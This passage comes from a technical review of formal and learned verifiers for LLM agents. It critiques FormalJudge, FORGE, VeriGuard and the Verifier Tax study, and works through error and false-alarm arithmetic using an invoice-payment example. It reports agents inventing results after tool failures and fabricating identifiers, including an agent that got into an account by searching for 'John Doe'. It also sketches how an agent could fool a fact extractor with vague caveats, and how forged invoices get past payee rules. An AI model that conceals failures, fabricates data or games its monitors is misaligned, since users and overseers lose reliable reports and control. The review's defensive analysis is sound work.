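3. An LLM writes a specification that combines the facts into a verdict. The specification is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
4. Dafny passes the specification to the solver Z3, which returns the verdict.

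In the paper's introductory example, a user has a budget of $800 for a trip to Paris and wants the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but FormalJudge rejects the run because the dates differ by one day, an error that an LLM judge might miss.

The specification in this example is itself mistranslated. The user wanted the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the formula requires only

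check-in date ≥ arrival date

A hotel booking that began a week after the flight landed would pass. Z3 could not detect the error, because the formula is valid and Z3 has no access to the user's sentence.

Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with several LLM judges on three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe tool use, VitaBench covers constraints in tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results when their tools fail. The table gives accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, averaged over the seven agent models in the paper's results.

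| Benchmark | LLM judge | LLM that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge had the highest accuracy for every agent model on every benchmark. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6 percentage points over the plain LLM judge, although the entries in their main table average 17.7.

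The labels used to score verdicts are less reliable. According to the main text, three frontier models voted on the correct verdict for each run, and one of them was Claude Opus 4.5, the judge under test. For VitaBench, the appendix names Claude Opus 4.5 as the only source of labels. The method's VitaBench score therefore measures agreement with an LLM judge, even though the method is meant to avoid the unreliability of such judges.

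The Deceivers labels are more independent because they come from the design of the experiment. Zhou and colleagues broke the agent's tools and expected a run to be deceptive if the agent then gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. FormalJudge's first formula for deception is

tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ ¬disclosed

This is almost the same as the definition used to label this benchmark, which helps explain why the gain is largest here. The result is encouraging for cases where someone can define a violation this precisely, but nobody has such a definition for the annual contract.

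### Does the solver explain the gain?

Zhou and colleagues attribute FormalJudge's lead over Python scripts to mathematical guarantees. They argue that a Python script checks one particular execution and may contain bugs, whereas a Dafny specification comes with a proof that covers all possible inputs.

In the worked examples, however, FormalJudge also checks a single execution. The extractor's answers go into the Dafny code as constants, for instance `tool_had_error := true`, and the verdict is the value of a short Boolean formula. The formula would have the same value in Python, given the same constants. The settings for the Deceivers experiment list Python as the language Dafny compiled to, "for execution speed".

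A more likely explanation is the way FormalJudge collects its facts. On Deceivers, it asks an LLM 15 separate questions about each run. In the Python baseline, an LLM instead wrote a script that had to detect tool errors and disclosures by itself, presumably by searching the text. It is hard to write a script that recognises every way of admitting a failure. Giving the same 15 answers to a Python version of the same formula would isolate the effect of the solver, but the main results do not include that comparison.

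A solver is useful when we need to prove something about many inputs at once, for example that no combination of facts lets the agent pay an unapproved account or that two rules never contradict each other.

### Can an agent persuade the extractor?

Zhou and colleagues claim that their architecture is immune to persuasive manipulation because the solver works only on facts and ignores the agent's explanations. This is true of the solver, but the extractor has to read the agent's closing message to determine whether the agent disclosed a problem, and for several other questions it also reads the agent's intermediate steps. An agent could add a vague caveat to an invented answer, such as "some figures may be approximate", and if the extractor counts this as disclosure, the formula above becomes false. In the invoice task, the extractor would have to read the attacker's email.

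The paper's robustness test does not settle this, because none of its 14 attack strategies is meant to mislead the extractor. GPT-4.1 used these strategies, such as exceeding a budget or drifting gradually from the task, to insert violations into recorded runs, and GPT-5 confirmed 348 of the results as real violations. FormalJudge's detection rate stayed stable across four levels of attack, but every sample contained a violation, so a verifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

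Another experiment on Deceivers better supports the use of narrow questions. With FormalJudge, a judge model with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate on runs by an agent model with 72 billion. It seems a small model can often answer simple questions about a larger model's work. But these agents were reacting to broken tools and had no reason to mislead that particular judge. An agent trained against the 15 questions might learn to phrase its answers in ways that mislead the judge.

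FORGE's rules can also use learned facts. In one case study, an assistant tells a user's manager when the user is free, and a rule blocks any reply that reveals why the user is busy. An LLM decides whether the reply contains a reason. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a single missed reason is a privacy breach and that the error rate under attack is an open problem.

### The arithmetic of ten facts

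Suppose a verdict depends on ten facts and the extractor gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are right is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

For all ten facts to be right in 99% of cases, each would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. If an agent took 20 actions and each needed ten new facts, an extractor that got each fact right about 97% of the time would complete the run without a mistake about 0.2% of the time.

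A wrong fact does not always produce a wrong verdict, and its effect depends on the rule. Suppose a payment is allowed only if all ten facts are true, and the extractor is equally likely to err in either direction. A legitimate payment is then blocked in 26% of cases. Now take a forbidden payment for which exactly one of the facts is false. It passes only if the extractor gets that fact wrong and the other nine right:

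0.03 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 2.3%

So this rule raises many false alarms but misses few violations. FormalJudge's formula for concealed tool failures does the opposite, because it flags a run only if the extractor gets three facts right. At 97% accuracy per fact, it misses 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9% of such failures, unless another formula catches them.

FORGE's airline translations provide a real example. Neither the hand-written policy nor the faulty translation recognised the customer's phrasing as a reason for cancelling. This extraction error did no harm under the hand-written policy, because the customer qualified on other grounds, but it blocked the cancellation under the translation.

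Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads an email may get several facts wrong at once. The probability that all ten facts are right lies between 70%, if no two errors ever occur together, and 97%, if all ten always occur together. Correlated errors therefore make a completely correct set of facts more likely, but they also make repeated checks less useful.

Suppose the system extracts each fact three times and takes the majority answer. The table shows the effect if each attempt is still wrong 3% of the time.

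| Errors across the three attempts | Majority wrong on one fact | All ten facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.26% | 97% |
| One third of errors common to all three | 1.1% | 89% |
| All errors common to all three | 3% | 74% |

Asking the same model the same question again probably ranks near the bottom of the table. Zhou and colleagues run their extractor at temperature zero, where the model chooses its most likely answer, so a second attempt would mostly repeat the first.

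Reducing the number of facts that a model has to extract helps more. For the invoice agent, code can read the proposed account and amount from the tool call's arguments, and earlier payments from the bank's records. If a model has to extract only the supplier's name, the account and the total on the invoice, the probability that all three are right rises to 91%.

Even perfect extraction does not make a statement true. If an attacker emailed a forged invoice, the extractor would correctly copy its account number and amount, and the payment would match the invoice.

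The extractor's confidence is also lost before the solver runs. A Datalog fact is either present or absent, so the system has to record facts extracted with 60% and 99% confidence as equally true. Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending the language so that the final decision accounts for this uncertainty.

### Reviewing the rules

Someone reviewing a rule has to compare it with an intention that exists only in ordinary language or in somebody's head, which is hard even for experts. The hand-written airline policy for FORGE requires the customer's confirmation before an agent changes a reservation, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation counts, even one about a different reservation. A customer who agrees to one change has therefore met this condition for the next. Palumbo and colleagues document this behaviour, but a reviewer reading only the predicate `UserConfirmed()` could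 easily overlook it.

Concrete cases are easier to judge than formulas. For each requirement, a reviewer can write one action the rule should allow and one it should block, then run both. A single permitted cancellation among the recorded decisions could have exposed the faulty airline translation. A solver can also search for unusual cases, such as the largest payment the rule allows without approval.

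This is practical for a company policy but less so for a single request. A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice will not review a Python contract first. They might read a list of consequences, such as "one payment, 1,200 euros, to the account ending in 4417, by Friday". They would then notice an extra zero, or the annual fee if it appeared on the list. But if the agent learns the account number only during the run, the user can't confirm it until then, and the review becomes another approval prompt.

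### What "formally verified" means here

VeriGuard's proof establishes a statement about a function. If x stands for the function's arguments, then

for every x, if C_pre(x) is true, p finishes on x and its answer satisfies C_post

The statement contains no agent, no email and no user. To conclude from it that a payment was what the user wanted, one has to assume four more things:

- The constraints express what the user meant.
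- The extracted arguments correctly describe the payment and the circumstances that the rule depends on.
- Every payment goes through the function, and the arguments meet its precondition.
- Nagini and Python work as the proof assumes.

FormalJudge's result is narrower because it concerns one run. It establishes the formula's value for the facts the extractor supplied. On VitaBench the system also used what the appendix calls a "Semantic LLM" and an "Aggregator LLM", so the verdict there did not come from the solver alone. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the LLMs that decompose the requirements and extract the facts.

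Calling either system a "formally verified agent" would therefore be misleading, because the phrase suggests a proof about the agent's behaviour or its faithfulness to the user. An accurate description for VeriGuard is "policy code proved to meet a generated contract".

The difference matters most when people rely on the label. A company that believes its payment agent is verified might stop asking employees to approve large transfers. If the rule requires the payee to match the invoice, and the extractor correctly copies the account from the forged email, the function will approve the redirected payment, as its contract requires. With no employee to question the change of bank, the 1,200 euros would go to the attacker.

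## What verifiers cost in live tasks

When a monitor blocks a payment, the invoice is still unpaid. Whether the agent finishes the task safely depends on what it does next, and only tests with live agents can measure that.

### After a failed check

The simplest response is to stop the run. This limits the damage but leaves the user to finish the job, possibly without knowing how far the agent got.

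The harness can instead tell the agent why it blocked the call. In Xiao and colleagues' system, each rule specifies whether a violation leads to a block, a safe alternative or a question to a person. The agent receives the rule's name, a short explanation and any required next step, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) prepares for blocked calls before the run starts. A model writes a plan as a graph of states and tool calls. The program verifier Dafny then checks that every path through the plan satisfies the policy and that the agent can't get stuck partway. During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart and may depart from them. A monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule, and the flowchart then shows a permitted way forward. If the planner runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the best partly verified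 plan and relies on the monitor for the rest.

The harness can also ask the user, who may know something the agent doesn't, provided that someone is there to answer.

If a check fails after the agent has acted, the remaining option is to undo the action. Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not bring back money it has already sent. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a record of past effects that survives a restore and limiting the number of recovery attempts. The agent can sometimes take an offsetting action, such as asking the supplier for a refund, but that can fail too.

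Retrying is also risky. If the bank's confirmation never arrives, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt had no effect, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the service recognises duplicates. Even duplicate detection can fail after a restore, because the agent may word its request slightly differently and the server may treat the request as new.

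### Safe steps and unfinished tasks

An agent can fail a task even if a monitor blocks every bad action. Suppose a rule allows payments only to known accounts, so the monitor blocks a payment to a new supplier. The agent might keep proposing the same payment until the run ends, or it might send the money to another supplier's account, which satisfies the rule but is worse than not paying.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to get stuck. If an agent finds a permitted alternative 80% of the time when the verifier blocks an action, it will get past all the blocks in a task with three of them only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time.

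### The Verifier Tax study

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, a study from March 2026. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from tau-bench. Each model worked in three architectures:

- **Tool-Calling** has no verifier. The model proposes a call and the environment executes it.
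- **Triad** uses the same model as planner, actor and verifier. The verifier applies general checks, such as whether the agent has established the customer's identity.
- **Triad-Safety** adds the company's policy rules to the verifier's prompt.

After a rejection, the actor could revise its proposal. It had up to three attempts per turn, after which the harness accepted the last one regardless. With three repetitions of each task, the study covered 2,970 runs.

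A script searched the records for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without explicit confirmation, and using invented identifiers. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed without a violation.

| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
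| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, with the highest rate on GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks. They conclude that verifiers can identify violations but agents can't find compliant alternatives.

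The "tax" is the extra computation. The architectures with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's average rose from 11.6 calls per run to 25.0 with Triad-Safety. Some of the increase comes from the planner, so verification alone adds less than these figures.

Sah and colleagues also examined the effect of allowing more turns, but did not vary the length or difficulty of the tasks. GLM-4-9B without a verifier completed 14.7% of airline tasks by turn 10 and 28.7% by turn 30. GPT-OSS-20B gained little after turn 15. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the latter model's limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 added nothing. The safe success rate stayed near zero throughout.

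### Why so few runs were safe

Safe success rates were between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one never lowered them, so the verifiers did not cause the low rates. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless list the low rates in their survey as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success.

The 94.1% is also hard to reconcile with the violations the script found. The script found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, so at least 280 of the 345 runs with Triad-Safety must have contained one. If those were the 5.9% of violations that the verifier missed, it would have had to reject about 4,500 others. But the whole study contains only 2,414 sequences of rejections, over 95% of which consist of a single rejection, so the verifier and the script must have been counting different things.

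One possible reason is that the verifier's prompt requires it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such tools to establish identity. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 and gained access to an account. A verifier following the prompt would have approved that search. Sah and colleagues propose a programmatic check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result, but they did not test it.

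The reported recovery rates are also weak evidence. The reported success rate after an intervention was 21% for GPT-OSS-20B's airline runs and almost zero in retail. These rates count unsafe successes, and the retail rate for that model covers only three rejections, all classed as safety-related. After rejections classed as policy-related, 17.4% of its retail runs with Triad-Safety succeeded.

Across both models, only 21.3% of the runs without a rejection or tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with rejections only and 7.7% of those with both. Dantas and colleagues describe agents trying one fabricated identifier after another while a monitor keeps blocking them, but only 28 runs had three or more consecutive rejections.

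The study therefore shows that nearly every completed task can still violate the policy even when an LLM verifier rejects many proposals. The results provide little evidence about formal monitors, which the study did not test, or about stronger agents.

### Replications and later tests

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the result and gave it their lowest certainty rating. They cite two benchmarks with a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety constraint, although nothing blocked its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety substantially narrowed the gap.

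Tests with deterministic checks have given better results. On tau-bench, Kamath and colleagues' formal monitor slightly raised the share of tasks that stronger models completed in compliance with the policy. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four hand-written gates to the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Each gate compares a proposed change with the booking database. With GPT-4o mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

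Blocking helped because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without an error message. A wrongful cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so preventing it can allow the task to succeed. The gates did not improve results in the retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes.

The gate for baggage rules was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, and the agent failed all five trials.

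In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating what an agent does after a gate blocks an action. In their tasks, an agent must complete a protective step, such as scanning a file, before a sensitive one, such as uploading it. They made the protective service fail and compared three agents with the same tools: one with no defense, one with a gate that only blocked, and one with a gate that also gave guidance on recovery. Of 864 runs, 97 skipped a required protection, all of them by the agent with no defense.

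Guidance made a difference for some models. When the service failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the help, since it completed nearly every task with blocking alone. (The confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's gain reaches zero.)

Soteria also gives agents a way to continue their tasks. On 207 tasks with four models, it had no policy violations and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative. These results also depend on the work of preparing its specifications, which a model drafted and people corrected.

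These studies measure different things, and none repeats Sah and colleagues' design. But together they make it unlikely that blocking usually leads to safe success rates below 5%. An accurate rule and a useful explanation can make a capable agent more successful.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of 50 actions is

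1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

To keep the share of tasks interrupted by false alarms below 5%, the false alarm rate per action would have to be about 0.1%. If false alarms cluster in a few unusual tasks, fewer tasks are interrupted, but those tasks are interrupted repeatedly.

An agent can still complete its task after a verifier interrupts it. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a gate that reads a model's internal states, with a threshold set to flag 10% of harmless actions. Over 204 harmless AgentDojo runs, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks both with and without the gate. With FORGE's argument policy, by contrast, the agent finished only about a quarter of the harmless runs in which the policy blocked something.

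False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Take the five temporal rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested, which flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs, and suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a successful attack. In a million runs:

- 1,000 contain an attack, and the monitor flags 701 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 292,700 of them.

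The share of alarms that are right is

701 / (701 + 292,707) ≈ 0.24%

or about one in 420. Across the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate, the answer ranges from one in 315 to one in 540. For half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about 0.07% of harmless runs.

How often an alarm is correct also depends on how common attacks are. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) assumes a rate of 1%, which is close to an estimate for résumés but higher than estimates for web pages. At that rate, about one alarm in 42 would point to a real attack.

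A monitor like this can still be useful as a first filter. It would raise about 293 alarms per 1,000 runs. An automated second check that takes one second per alarm would finish in about five minutes, while a person spending a minute on each would need nearly five hours. But the second check can also miss the attack, and people who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one are likely to stop reading them.

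### Formal monitors, learned verifiers and combinations

Most published figures for formal and learned verifiers come from different tasks, but Xiao and colleagues tested both on the same ones, from SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark with explicit procedures. With no check, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures permitted and held back on 32% of those they forbade. With a formal monitor, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and held back on 98% of the forbidden ones. With an LLM guard, it also held back on 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones.

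This comparison favours the formal monitor because SOPBench supplies each procedure as structured constraints, which leaves little to translate. Two of the three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, which makes the software they developed the monitor from.

Figures marked with a dagger (†) in the table come from tests other than SOPBench. These tests use different tasks and units, so their figures are not comparable with one another or with the SOPBench figures.

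| | Formal monitor | Learned verifier | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No covered call breaks the rule, if every call reaches the monitor and its facts are right | None for an individual action | The formal guarantee, if the learned facts are also right |
| Coverage | Order, amounts, counts and sources | Meaning, such as whether a request covers a contract | Both |
| Who writes the rules | Developers, sometimes from a model's draft | Developers, in ordinary language | Developers or a model |
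| False alarms and lost work | 90% of permitted tasks completed (Xiao and colleagues); 29.3% of harmless runs flagged† (Kekatos and colleagues) | 24% of permitted tasks completed (Xiao and colleagues); 0.4% of harmless actions blocked† (Anthropic) | 95.1% to 97.2% of VeriGuard's verdicts correct, counting misses as well as false alarms† |
| Delay | 0.135 seconds per task (Xiao and colleagues) | 1.34 seconds per task (Xiao and colleagues); 1.6 to 2.2 times the model calls, including a planner† (Sah and colleagues) | No comparable measurement |
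| Auditability | The same trace gives the same verdict, and a report can name the broken rule | The model can give a reason, but its verdict may change on repetition | The rule is repeatable, but someone must check the extracted facts |
| Under attack | Forged records fooled one payee rule in 94.0% of the banking runs it had flagged, and its corrected version in none† (Kekatos and colleagues) | Claude Code's classifier missed 7% of Apollo Research's attacks after improvements† (Anthropic) | No measured rate for attacks on FormalJudge's extractor |

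A system can also require both a formal and a learned verifier to approve an action. An attack then has to get past both, but a false alarm from either one blocks legitimate work.

### Matching the check to the action

Not every action is worth checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the second.

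The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the account is wrong, that a wrong payment loses the whole amount, and that refusing to pay costs 30 euros in late fees. A check costs one euro and gives the right answer 90% of the time. For a payment of θ euros, the expected costs are:

- Pay without checking: 0.02θ
- Refuse: 30
- Check, then pay only if the check confirms the account: 0.002θ + 4.48

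In the last line, 0.002θ is the expected loss from wrong accounts that the check confirms. The 4.48 euros are the cost of the check plus the late fees when it rejects the account.

Paying without checking is cheapest below about 250 euros. Between 250 and about 12,760 euros, the agent should check first, as with the 1,200-euro invoice. Above about 12,760 euros, refusing is cheapest, because even a positive result leaves too much risk. The user would then need a more reliable check, such as a phone call to the supplier.

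These numbers are invented, and the 2% would not hold if an attacker chose when to send a forged email. But the calculation shows why reversibility matters. If the bank holds payments until evening and the user can cancel them, a mistake costs much less and fewer payments need checking in advance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, which estimates such costs for each action. In a simulated test, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy and approved no harmful actions, but it allowed only 44% of the proposed actions to proceed.

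For the invoice agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Cost of a miss | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Low | Review afterwards |
| Pay a known account | Rarely | Limited by a spending cap | Formal rule on payee, amount and number of payments |
| Pay a new account | Rarely | High | Formal rule that holds the payment until the user confirms the account |
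| Accept a year's contract | Rarely | High | Learned verifier with a low threshold, then the user |
| Delete the payment records | Not without a backup | High | Outright ban |

A low threshold is practical for contracts because the agent seldom encounters one. If only 2 of the 50 actions in a task go to a verifier with a 1% false alarm rate, it interrupts about 2% of harmless tasks, compared with 39% if it checks all 50. The harness must still identify which actions to send. The annual fee looks like an ordinary payment to a known account, so the rule for those payments must allow only one payment per request and send any second payment to the learned verifier.
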